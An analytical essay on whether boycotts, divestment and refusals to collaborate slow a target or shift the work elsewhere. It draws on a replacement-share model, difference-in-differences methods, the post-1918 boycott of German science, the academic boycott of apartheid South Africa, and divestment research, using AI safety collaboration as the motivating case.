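# Does refusing to work with problematic actors slow dangerous AI or move it elsewhere?

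## How a refusal could slow its target, and how to tell

Scientists, universities, investors and companies sometimes refuse to work with a government, an army or an organisation tied to one because they object to what it does. After the First World War, for example, scholars in the Allied countries shut German colleagues out of international science. Many recent refusals have concerned artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who refuse often hope to slow a use of it that they think is dangerous. Whether they succeed depends largely on how the target responds, and in particular on whether it finds someone else to work with.

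Suppose a researcher designs tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. A laboratory funded by a foreign government invites her to a two-year joint project on such tests. The laboratory also supplies that government's army, and she thinks some of the army's uses of AI are dangerous. If she accepts, her methods may make the laboratory's models more capable as well as safer. If she declines, the laboratory may hire someone less careful, or drop the safety work and continue its other work.

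Such invitations are plausible. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. They warn that joint safety work can advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up with another, expose sensitive information, or give a malicious partner the chance to plant a backdoor in a shared system. The severity of these risks depends on the research area. Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) and on shared protocols to be more suitable for cooperation between rivals than shared infrastructure or evaluations. The project in the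 example is on evaluations, one of the less suitable areas.

### What counts as a refusal, and of whom

A refusal is a decision to withhold work, money, access or partnership from an actor, the target, because of what it does or might do. In an academic boycott, scholars organise to stop publishing, meeting or doing research with the scholars or institutions of a country or organisation. In divestment, an investor responds to a company's conduct by selling its stake, or by declining to buy one or to lend. Severing a partnership ends an existing agreement, so the target loses something it had planned around. A company can also decline a contract or close its products to certain customers. In a conditional partnership, cooperation goes ahead if the partner accepts stated limits, with the threat of refusal if it does not.

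A state-linked developer is an organisation that builds AI and that a government or army owns, funds, directs or relies on. The definition is deliberately broad, because one based on ownership alone would include a state laboratory in Beijing but exclude a private company in California whose models an army depends on. It also includes a university group with one defence grant, so knowing that a developer is state-linked reveals little about how dangerous it is.

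Whether an actor is "problematic" is a matter of judgement. A researcher in Beijing can object to a Pentagon supplier on the same grounds that a researcher in Boston gives for avoiding a Chinese army laboratory, and each may regard the other's employer as the dangerous one. People also disagree about which refusals are legitimate, whatever their effect. In 2006 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) opposed systematic academic boycotts, but accepted that individual academics may decline to cooperate with people or institutions they disagree with. The AAUP's *Statement on Academic Boycotts* (2024) dropped the blanket opposition. It accepts boycotts of universities that violate academic freedom or the rights it depends on, and rules out targeting individual scholars for ordinary academic work. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects that systematic boycotts interfere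 with each academic's right to decide whom to engage with. Neither position gives much guidance to a researcher who objects to what an army does with software, because a laboratory can build that software without restricting anyone's freedom to publish.

### What can happen to the target

Suppose she says no. The laboratory may lose capability, meaning it cannot do something without her. It may lose time and do the same thing later. It may change its conduct, for instance by giving up the army contract. Or the work may relocate, continuing with another partner, supplier, investor or country. These outcomes can overlap. If a laboratory spends four months looking for a substitute and then carries on as before, it has lost time and the work has relocated. In a field where most methods eventually become public, a laboratory will often recover a lost capability later, so it will have lost only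 time.

A refusal reduces its target's capability most directly when few people can do the work. Losing one of the only three people in the world who can do it sets the target back, but losing one of three thousand probably does not. Refusals can also slow the target less directly by raising its costs. With fewer partners to choose from, it has to pay more for each, but this slows it only if its budget is tight, and the budgets of armies often are not. Stigma works by deterring people who never received an invitation, such as a graduate who applies elsewhere or the staff of a second university who let an agreement lapse. It builds slowly, and its effects are hard to count because nobody records the applications that were never sent.

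To change a target's conduct, a refuser usually needs to make a threat it can withdraw. A target that expects to lose the partner whatever it does has no reason to give anything up, so a refusal that states its conditions is more likely to change the target's behaviour than one that simply condemns it. The target must also value the partner more than the conduct at issue. When a threat works, the target gives way and the partner stays, so a list of completed refusals over-represents failed threats.

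Refusing can also backfire in two other ways. A target that has lost a foreign supplier has a reason to build its own replacement, and once it has done so, the supplier can no longer slow it by withholding supply. The same refusal can therefore look like a success after one year and a mistake after five. A refuser that leaves a joint project also loses most of its ability to see what is going on, object to it and insist on tests.

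The effect of a refusal also depends on what is withheld. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A rule against ever helping a rival's weapons programme would have prevented this exchange. The researcher in the example faces the same difficulty, because refusing to do safety work slows that work first, and slows the dangerous work only if the laboratory cannot continue without the safety work.

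### A simple model of the loss

The replacement share is the part of the lost contribution that the target makes up from other partners or its own resources. With it, the loss in any month is

loss = contribution × (1 − replacement share)

and the total is the sum over the months in question.

Suppose a partner who supplies 20% of a project's output leaves. The target finds no substitute for 6 months, so the replacement share is 0 and it loses 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 months of normal output. It then finds a substitute who is 90% as good, so the replacement share rises to 0.9 and it loses another 18 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.36 months of output over the remaining 18 months. The total loss over 24 months is 1.56 months of output, or 6.5%. The target would have lost 4.8 months of output, or 20%, with no substitute, and nothing with an immediate and equally good one.

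The answer moves with the delay and with the quality of the substitute. For the same partner over the same 24 months, the target loses the following number of months of output:

| Months without a substitute | Substitute equally good | 90% as good | 50% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 (2%) | 2.40 (10%) |
| 3 | 0.60 (2.5%) | 1.02 (4.25%) | 2.70 (11.25%) |
| 6 | 1.20 (5%) | 1.56 (6.5%) | 3.00 (12.5%) |
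| 12 | 2.40 (10%) | 2.64 (11%) | 3.60 (15%) |

Near the values in the worked example, each extra month of searching reduces output by 0.18 months, and a ten-point drop in quality reduces it by 0.36 months, about as much as two extra months of searching. Over five years, the departure in the worked example reduces output by 2.28 months, which is more in total but only 3.8% of output. Because the percentage depends on the period measured, the two should be reported together.

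Lost output delays a project that has a fixed amount of work to finish. A job that would have taken 24 months takes about 25.6 in the worked example, and 30 if no substitute ever comes.

The replacement share can also fall below zero. Suppose the partner's departure disrupts colleagues who relied on her, and total output drops by 25% for those first 6 months, although she supplied only 20%. The replacement share is then −0.25, and the loss over 24 months rises from 1.56 to 1.86 months. This could plausibly happen in research, where losing a co-author can reduce a scientist's output by more than the co-author's own share of the work.

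The share can also exceed 1 if the substitute is better than the partner who left. A substitute who is 10% better and arrives after the same 6 months adds only 0.02 extra months of output each month, so the target needs five years to make up the 1.2 months it lost while searching. The refusal would have sped the project up only after that.

All of this assumes that the contribution is known, but it seldom is. The model also counts only the target's output, so it leaves out changes in conduct and does not distinguish a substitute who accepts safety tests from one who ignores them.

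### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued about the replacement share for decades, usually in the context of career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, the difference she makes is one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harms. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company adds no carbon dioxide if an equally productive engineer would otherwise have taken the job, and she may even reduce emissions if she cares about them and the other engineer does not. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

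Applied to refusals, the argument favours taking part. Bernard Williams gave the best-known version in 1973. George, a chemist opposed to chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and learns that if he declines, it will go to a man who will pursue the work far more zealously. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to decline, but someone who cared only about slowing the weapons' development would tell him to accept.

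One reply is that substitutes are imperfect. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, used the replaceability argument in its early years and later retracted part of it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that some skilled posts stay empty when the best candidate declines, and that the next candidate is usually worse. If a job appears to do great harm, the harm is still large even if the true effect is only half the apparent one. The organisation apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, a claim it had used as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It advised people to investigate their particular case, for example by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

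The person who fills a vacancy also leaves one behind, which somebody else must fill, and so on down a chain, as Todd (2012) observes in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If the laboratory's new partner abandons a project on crop yields to join, the refusal has drawn skill towards the army. If the new partner comes from another army's laboratory, total military work may fall a little.

A different reply is that a project might stall if fewer than some number of experts take part, and any one refusal might bring it below that number. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, shows that this reply fails if someone is certain to step in, because the refusal then leaves the number of participants unchanged and its expected effect is nil. But certainty is a strong assumption, and Venkatesh does not make it for most real cases. Under a cap-and-trade scheme,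 for instance, a carbon permit that one firm leaves unused goes to another firm. Some emissions need no permit, though, so a person who emits a tonne less probably cuts the total by less than a tonne but more than nothing. A cancelled defence contract may well be similar, with much of the money going to a rival bidder and some of the work never getting done.

A refusal may slow its target more by influencing other potential partners than by leaving a vacancy. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on a 1975 article by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, explains his idea of a spiral, in which a party that loses votes looks less worth voting for and so loses more. Refusals could spread in the same way. If ten laboratories can do a piece of work, the first refusal may not slow the target at all, but the tenth stops the work. Only if a first refusal makes others easier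 does it have a larger effect than the model predicts, because each further refusal lengthens the search for a substitute and lowers the quality of the remaining candidates.

The last reply is that a person should not take part in a wrong even if it will happen anyway. The legal philosopher John Gardner found it puzzling that someone could be implicated in a wrong without having made any difference to it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, answers that a person can contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. If a motion needs three votes and four people vote for it, no single vote makes the difference, yet all four voters help to pass it. But Katz concludes that when a contribution is tiny, such as one shopper's purchase from a huge retailer, complicity alone will not usually show that it is wrong all things considered. A specialist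 on a small project contributes far more than a shopper, so the argument applies more strongly to her.

Avoiding complicity can justify a refusal even if it slows nothing, so that justification is not evidence that the refusal had an effect. A researcher who only wants no part in a laboratory's AI work for the army can decline without finding out what happens next. If she wants the army to have less capable AI, she needs to know whether the laboratory found someone else to do the work.

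### Separating the refusal from everything else

Comparing the target's output before and after a refusal is misleading because other things change at the same time. Suppose a laboratory published 100 papers in the year before a partner left and 130 in the year after, while similar laboratories that kept their partners went from 100 to 150. Although its output rose, the laboratory probably published 20 fewer papers than it would have if the partner had stayed.

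Difference-in-differences is the name for that second comparison:

effect = (target after − target before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

which here gives 30 − 50 = −20. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and describe it as the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. A famous use of it concerns wages. As *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger studied New Jersey's increase in its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. They compared fast-food employment there in February and November with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania, so that anything affecting both states alike would cancel out.

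The subtraction relies on assumptions that *What’s Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant’Anna and colleagues, 2023) sets out. The central one, parallel trends, is that without the refusal the target and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started at different levels. This may not hold for refusals, because people tend to refuse the laboratories whose rapid progress alarms them, and a fast-growing target would have pulled ahead of its peers anyway. The method would then understate how much the refusal slowed the target. Similar trends before the refusal make this assumption more plausible but do not prove it, and Roth and colleagues note that tests for earlier differences in trends often lack the statistical power to find them.

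Comparing a target before and after a refusal also assumes that the target did not react in advance. Refusals often follow months of open letters and public argument, and a target that expects one can hire or stockpile early. If it does, the "before" figure already reflects its response to the refusal.

The estimate assumes that the refusal does not affect the comparison group, which is false if work relocates there. Suppose the 20 papers that the target lost went to the comparison laboratory, which published 170 instead of 150. The formula now gives 30 − 70 = −40, twice the target's real loss, although the two laboratories together published as many papers as they would have without the refusal. Stigma can produce the opposite error. If the refusal also scares partners away from the comparison laboratory, so that it publishes only 140 papers, the estimate shrinks to −10. *Identification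 multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that an untreated neighbour may share a policy's spillover, so proximity does not make it a clean comparison. Trying several comparison groups helps, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

Another limit of difference-in-differences is that its standard calculations of uncertainty can perform poorly when only a few groups receive the treatment, as Roth and colleagues warn. Many refusals have a single target. The method suits a government campaign that discourages thousands of scientists from working with foreign colleagues well, but when one company loses one partner, the evidence has to come mostly from contracts, staff moves and dates, which can show who took over the work and how many months later.

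## Two academic boycotts: German science after 1918 and South Africa under apartheid

The Allied boycott of German science after the First World War affected thousands of scientists in many fields, which makes it well suited to difference-in-differences analysis. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this method in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* to estimate what scientists lost when the war and then the boycott cut them off from each other. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for the later boycott of South African universities, but two researchers asked the academics and librarians there what they had to go without.

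### Who excluded German scientists, and from what

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in the sciences, declared their support for the German army's actions in Belgium, where it had killed civilians and destroyed Leuven, including its university library. Prominent chemists on both sides then developed poison gas. Shortly before the war ended, Allied scientists announced that they would not resume personal relations with their enemies until the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria) could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations".

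More than 200 scientists from 12 Allied countries then founded the International Research Council, whose statutes excluded the former Central Powers. Even associations and conferences with no formal tie to the council kept out scientists from those countries. Every international conference barred Germans in 1919, about 85% did in 1920, and about half still did in 1924 and 1925. Germany had no delegates at the mathematicians' congresses of 1920 and 1924, but sent 106 in 1928. In 1922 the Allied majority on the council rejected a proposal by scientists from neutral countries to admit the Central Powers. The council invited them to join in June 1926, which ended the boycott, although the German academies declined.

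### What scientists lost

Iaria and colleagues combined worldwide listings of university professors with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, nominations for Nobel Prizes, and the text of more than 2.5 million American patents. They also checked the stamps Harvard's librarians used to record when each journal arrived. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. The delay was about 500 days in 1917, about 150 in 1919, and still about 100 between 1921 and 1923.

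Iaria and colleagues then sorted the references in 35,126 papers by whether the cited work came from the author's own country, from another country in the same camp, or from the other camp. After 1914 the share of references to recent work from the other camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share from home, a drop of about 85% from its pre-war level. Papers from neutral countries showed no such fall. Authors in the warring camps did not reduce their citations of pre-war foreign work in the same way, so Iaria and colleagues conclude that most of them did not know about the newer research, rather than knowing about it and leaving it out.

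To measure the effect of this ignorance, Iaria and colleagues studied 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, comparing fields that had depended heavily on the other camp's research with fields that had depended on it much less. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the other camp, mostly from Germany, against 6% for American biologists. Frontier research here means the papers in each field that have since gathered the most citations. In a field like American biochemistry, output after 1914 fell by about a third relative to a field like American biology, or by 0.15 papers per scientist per year. For Italian physicists, who were among the most dependent on the other camp, the relative fall was 55%.

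Scientists' output fell most when they lost access to the best research. For the same degree of dependence, scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers from the other camp lost 2.2 times as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much as the less productive half in absolute terms, though the less productive half lost a larger share of their previous output.

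The damage extended to technology. Iaria and colleagues counted the words that each scientist was the first to use in a paper's title, such as "magnetron", which an American physicist introduced in 1923. They then searched for these words in patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research introduced fewer new words, and fewer of their words appeared in patents. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell from about one in a thousand per year before the war to almost zero.

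The boycott hurt scientists on both sides. Each side cited the other less, and the drop was somewhat larger on the Allied side. The estimates of scientific output pool the two camps, but Iaria and colleagues find a similar decline in the United States alone. German scientists had received more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so the Allies were refusing to deal with the world's strongest scientific country and needed a substitute as much as Germany did.

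German scientists could still work with colleagues from neutral countries. Niels Bohr came from Denmark to Göttingen in 1922 to lecture on his latest theories of the atom, and Werner Heisenberg was in the audience. Three years later, with the boycott still in force, Heisenberg helped to found quantum mechanics.

### How much of the loss was due to the boycott

Ganguli and MacGarvie (2025), in *Science Without Borders?*, take these results as evidence that the boycott hurt both sides. The output estimates cannot establish that, because they compare the years before 1914 with all the years after it, including the war. Iaria and colleagues separate the periods only for citations and for the similarity of paper titles, which they measured with a program that recognises related terms. The figures below are changes from before the war, relative to research from the scientist's own country:

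| | War | Boycott | After the boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of references to the other camp | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Share of references to foreign countries in the same camp | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Similarity of titles to the other camp's (standard deviations) | −0.46 | −0.53 | −0.43 |

Contact between the camps was therefore at least as poor during the boycott as during the war. Part of this is a delayed effect of the war, because the references counted for a 1919 paper are to work published between 1915 and 1919. Year by year, citations of the other camp were lowest around the end of the war and the start of the boycott, then began to recover. This would fit a boycott that slowed the recovery more than it added new damage. The output of the most dependent scientists fell sharply soon after 1914, before the boycott began, and had not recovered by 1930, four years after it ended.

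Iaria and colleagues did a good deal to separate the loss of contact from the war's other effects. Their results hold when they compare scientists in the same field, camp and year, when they allow for combat and war deaths, and when they leave out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. But these checks do not distinguish contact lost because of the boycott from contact lost because of the war. The estimates are best read as the effect of a long isolation that began in 1914, and the boycott's share of that effect is unknown.

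There is no evidence in this history that the boycott changed German policy, and it is hard to see how it could have. Its organisers wanted to punish scientists for their part in the war, and the empire that had fought the war collapsed in November 1918. They named no specific reform that would end the boycott, and it ended because the Allied position softened.

The loss was also greater because scientists could see little of the other camp's work. Today a laboratory that loses a foreign partner can usually still read her papers online. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty now is picking out the best work from millions of papers, and that personal contact helps. A researcher who refuses to collaborate but keeps publishing withholds her advice and judgement, which is much less than German and Allied scientists withheld from each other.

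### An unevenly kept boycott of South Africa

Apartheid was the system of racial segregation and white rule that South Africa's National Party introduced after it came to power in 1948. In the late 1950s the government effectively barred Black students from white universities and set up separate, state-controlled institutions for them. The United Nations urged limits on cultural contact from 1962. The historian Dion Georgiou recounts in *Universities, Solidarity, and International Boycotts* that, at about the same time, Black academics and a minority of white academics in South Africa called for an international boycott of the country's universities. In 1980 the United Nations called for a partial academic boycott that would isolate apartheid's supporters in the universities and help its opponents. Scholars abroad observed the boycott only intermittently until the late 1980s.

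In *The Academic Boycott of South Africa*, Lancaster and Haricombe distinguish eight forms of boycott. Foreign scholars refused to visit South Africa or invite South Africans, to collaborate with South African scholars, or to examine theses at South African universities. Journals rejected South Africans' manuscripts, publishers withheld books and software, and conferences barred South African scholars. Some foreign institutions denied them access, and some would not recognise their degrees.

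The boycott varied by country. Japan, India, Finland and the Soviet Union routinely denied visas to South Africans, and Trinity College in Dublin threatened to dismiss staff who collaborated with them. Denmark stopped all book sales to South Africa. The 1986 American sanctions law exempted books, but University Microfilms, an American supplier of dissertations, cut South Africa off anyway. In Britain, the boycott became almost total after the World Archaeological Congress in Southampton turned away all South African and Namibian participants in 1986, according to *Moral?* (Davis, 2002). British libraries nevertheless kept lending to South African ones throughout.

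### What academics and librarians reported

In 1990 and 1991 Lancaster and Haricombe sent questionnaires to a random sample of 900 academics at 21 South African universities, with 300 each in the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. They received 513 replies, a response rate of 57%, and later interviewed 42 academics. By coincidence, about 57% of those who replied had also experienced some effect of the boycott. The commonest complaints were as follows:

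| Effect | Academics reporting it | Share of the 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scholars refused to visit | 155 | 30% |
| Books, journals or other information were hard to get | 153 | 30% |
| A conference abroad turned them away | 76 | 15% |
| Problems collaborating with scholars abroad | 48 | 9% |
| A foreign publisher rejected a manuscript | 31 | 6% |

Academics in the humanities and arts were the most likely to report effects of the boycott, but scientists were more likely to call them severe. Some scientists suspected sabotage because so many of the biological agents and antibodies they received from abroad were inactive. English-language universities reported more effects than Afrikaans ones, and the mostly Black universities reported the fewest.

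Most academics got round the boycott, for instance by ordering material through a third party in a friendlier country, which took longer and cost more. Some benefited from it. Lecturers who could not easily get foreign textbooks wrote their own, which suited local conditions better, and some departments turned from Dutch to South African literature. Many academics also felt isolated and unfairly treated, which tended to make them quarrel with local colleagues rather than cooperate more closely. Lancaster and Haricombe concluded that the boycott was more of an irritation than a true obstacle to research.

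They also questioned 28 research libraries, received 23 replies, and heard much the same. One librarian could not think of anything the library had failed to obtain: "in the end we were able to get it." Reuben Musiker, a former university librarian in Johannesburg who reviewed their book, mentions one exception, the dissertations from University Microfilms, which libraries could not get through intermediaries. One company's refusal to sell, where there was no good substitute, therefore deprived libraries of more than the refusals of many publishers whose books were on sale elsewhere. The fall in the South African currency, which Musiker attributes to the economic boycott, hurt library budgets more than the academic boycott did.

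Stellenbosch, an Afrikaans university where several apartheid-era prime ministers had studied, spent money to replace lost contacts. Baumert and Botha (2016), in *Internationalisation at Stellenbosch University during the international academic boycott*, found that various international activities continued there despite the boycott. According to Georgiou's summary of their study, the university spent more on research trips abroad and foreign visitors, and its share of students from outside South Africa grew, although fewer came from Western Europe after 1985. Academics who remembered the period as isolating often turned out, when questioned further, to have had foreign collaborators.

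The survey could overstate how widespread the boycott was if people with a grievance were keener to reply. It could also understate it, because some academics had stopped applying to foreign conferences or submitting to foreign journals and so had no rejections to report. The survey had no comparison group, and the replies do not show how much research South Africa would have produced without the boycott.

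Publication counts do not show clearly whether the boycott slowed South African science. Times Higher Education reported a count by Anastassios Pouris of the University of Pretoria in which South Africa's papers rose from 2,432 in 1984 to 3,592 in 2000, or 2.4% a year, while world science grew 3.7% a year. At the world's rate, South Africa would have reached about 4,350. But the boycott had ended by the first democratic election in 1994, six years before the period closes, so it can explain at most part of the gap. Sooryamoorthy's *Science and scientific collaboration in South Africa* concludes that the country's political troubles, including the boycott, did not badly affect the progress of its science.

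### Harming research and moving a government

The South African government did change its conduct. It entered talks with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, from 1987, released Nelson Mandela in 1990 and repealed the apartheid laws in 1991. Peter Ucko, who was secretary of the archaeologists' congress, told Davis that Mandela and Desmond Tutu had both credited the academic boycott with a major role. He said it shook officials who had not realised how much the world hated apartheid. This testimony is second-hand and comes from a man who had helped to run the boycott, but Mandela and Tutu were well placed to judge its effect.

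Lancaster and Haricombe thought the boycott was more a symbolic gesture than "an effective agent of change". That verdict goes beyond their evidence, because they questioned academics and librarians, not ministers. Officials can feel isolated even when the country's professors get their books by another route. The German case suggests that research can also suffer badly without any effect on policy. Apartheid kept the National Party in power, and the party probably would not have abandoned it for conference invitations alone.

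The academic boycott's effect on the outcome is probably impossible to measure. It was strongest in the late 1980s, when South Africa also faced trade sanctions, financial divestment, sporting isolation and unrest at home. No similar country faced all those other pressures without an academic boycott, so no comparison can isolate its effect. The talks with the ANC also began while the academic boycott was still gathering strength, so it is unlikely to have triggered them. Times Higher Education's *Mandela's death triggers memories of anti-apartheid struggle* (2013) suggests that the sporting boycott may have mattered most. Georgiou thinks it plausible that damage to university research added to the economic strain that pushed the government to negotiate. If the survey is right that the damage was slight, though, it cannot have added much.

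### Moral force and harm to the regime's critics

Some arguments for the boycott, like the complicity argument, would hold even if the government had never noticed it. The Norwegian education scholar Yngve Nordkvelle, whom Georgiou quotes, argued around 1990 that treating South African science as a full member of the international community helped sustain the oppression of the South African people. Lord Desai, an economist who thought boycotts a poor political tool, told Davis that they at least solve "the problem of conscience" by bearing witness to an injustice.

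Opponents replied that the boycott hurt the wrong people. The Israeli sociologist Baruch Kimmerling thought it had damaged progressive forces in South Africa and held back democracy there. Neville Alexander, a researcher in Cape Town, complained that it had left the country's academics almost completely ignorant of foreign work on multilingual teaching, a subject that mattered a great deal to a new South Africa. The survey gives this objection some support. The English-language universities were generally more critical of the government than the Afrikaans universities, and they had more foreign contacts to lose and reported more effects.

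In *Academic boycott*, Benatar (1991), a doctor at the University of Cape Town and an opponent of apartheid, argued that nobody had shown the boycott's benefits to outweigh its harm to medicine and education. He preferred "selective support", in which foreign colleagues help those who work against apartheid. A South African medical association had already moved from backing a total boycott to this position, because it thought that rewarding opponents of apartheid would do more for political change. But selective support requires someone to decide who counts as an opponent, and critics saw that as a political test for taking part in science.

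The objection to political tests was part of a broader one, that academic boycotts violate academic freedom. The AAUP's 2006 report *On Academic Boycotts* opposed them and argued that a boycott is usually at least one step removed from its real target. It is meant to change state policy, but it cuts off academics, including some who might help to change it. The AAUP had supported divestment from South Africa while keeping its scholarly contacts open.

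Nordkvelle answered that the South African state had already taken away academic freedom, above all from Black academics, and that much of the freedom the boycott restricted was therefore a privilege of white academics. When the AAUP changed its position in 2024, it argued similarly that scholars who boycott a university where colleagues lack basic rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, may be defending academic freedom. The Academic Engagement Network rejects this argument in its *Response to the AAUP's "Statement on Academic Boycotts"* (2024), maintaining that boycotts contradict the principles of open inquiry and free exchange.

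The AAUP's rule that boycotts should spare individual scholars is hard to apply, because an institution does its academic work through its scholars. Mona Baker, a professor in Manchester who removed two Israeli academics from the boards of her journals in 2002, said she was boycotting their institutions and did not know how else to do it. The rule would have ruled out much of what South African academics faced in the 1980s, when foreign colleagues turned them away from conferences, rejected their manuscripts and refused to work with them.

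## Divestment from South Africa, Sudan, coal and a facial recognition company

Opponents of apartheid also put pressure on companies that did business in South Africa. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* Investors have since divested from an oil company in Sudan, coal, and an Israeli start-up that made facial recognition software. One investor's dollar buys as much as another's, whereas a scholar's knowledge can be hard to replace, so the replacement share for divestment should be close to 1 unless something keeps other investors away.

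### How selling shares might hurt a company

When a university sells its shares in an arms manufacturer, the buyer pays the university, and the manufacturer neither gains nor loses cash. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale might still affect the company. The new shareholder might vote for better conduct, but this is unlikely, because the seller left over the company's conduct and the buyer probably cares less about it. The other way is through the company's cost of capital, which is the return that investors demand for funding it.

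The seller accepts a lower price to attract a buyer. The buyer then earns a higher return on the same expected profits, and the company must offer new investors that higher return too. Some projects are no longer worth funding, so the company invests less and grows more slowly.

Willing buyers weaken each of these steps. If many investors have no objection to the company and think its shares are about as good as any others, a tiny discount will persuade them to buy, and that hardly changes the company's cost of capital. A company that pays for new projects out of its profits may not need outside investors for years. If it does drop a project, a competitor with less scrupulous shareholders can take it up.

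Berk and van Binsbergen put this into a formula for how much the refusal raises the cost of capital of the targeted companies relative to the others:

rise ≈ market risk premium × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset, about 6% a year. V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's value, and γ is the share of investors' wealth held by people who refuse to own those companies' shares. The fraction γ / (1 − γ) therefore measures how much of the targeted stock the refusers leave for other investors to buy, relative to those investors' wealth. The last term depends on ρ, the correlation between the returns of the targeted shares and those of the rest. If the two always rose and fell together, ρ would be 1 and the effect would disappear, because an investor could swap one for the other without taking more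 risk.

For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that γ is 2%, V is 27% and ρ is 0.93. The cost of capital then rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They also tried other values:

| Wealth of those who refuse | Targeted share of the market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
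| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |

The 33% in the last row is among the highest estimates of socially conscious investment, and comes from industry groups that represent such investors.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn $10 million a year indefinitely. If investors demand a return of 10%, the project is worth what it costs. If they demand 10.0044%, it is worth about $44,000 less, so divestment on today's scale would stop only projects that were already very close to breaking even. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that socially responsible investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, the formula gives a rise in the required return of about 0.9 percentage points, which would reduce the project's value to about $92 million.

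They tested the prediction on share prices between 2002 and 2021, using an index of American companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. The world's largest social index fund tracks this index. Joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Luo and Balvers (2017), by contrast, conclude in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* that investors earn an extra return for bearing the risk of boycotts, and that this premium varies with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors. Companies bear the cost of this extra return, so divestment probably has some effect on their cost of capital. But a higher cost of capital does not necessarily improve a company's conduct, because a polluter that is short of money may put off buying cleaner equipment.

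### South Africa's shares and South Africa's loans

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) tested whether the campaign against apartheid affected share prices. It used an event study, which compares how a share moved around a piece of news with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market. The study covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, when the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto. The paper also examined companies' announcements that they were leaving the country.

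Neither kind of news had much discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to the companies doing too little business in South Africa for it to matter to their shareholders. They also found weak evidence that institutions bought more shares in companies that had left. They suggest that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". In a lecture reported by the Daily Bruin (2014), Welch said that even the 1986 sanctions, which restricted trade and bank lending, seemed to have had no economic effect.

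That goes beyond what an event study can show. The method detects only the effects of news that surprises traders. If they had expected sanctions for months, share prices would have adjusted long before Congress voted. The method also cannot measure political effects, such as a government's fear of isolation.

Bank loans proved harder to replace than shareholders. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The loans fell due within months, and no other banks were ready to take them over. The currency plunged, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Chase acted largely because unrest had made the loans look risky, and only partly because of apartheid.

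### Talisman leaves Sudan

In 1998 Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company, bought a 25% stake in Sudan's main oil consortium. The state oil companies of China, Malaysia and Sudan held the rest. Sudan's government was fighting a civil war against rebels in the south, and campaigners accused the consortium of helping to fund the government's side. In 2000 a Canadian government mission reported that military aircraft had operated from the consortium's airstrip. Some North American pension funds sold their Talisman shares. In 2001 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred oil companies working in Sudan from American stock exchanges, but the final law did not include the ban.

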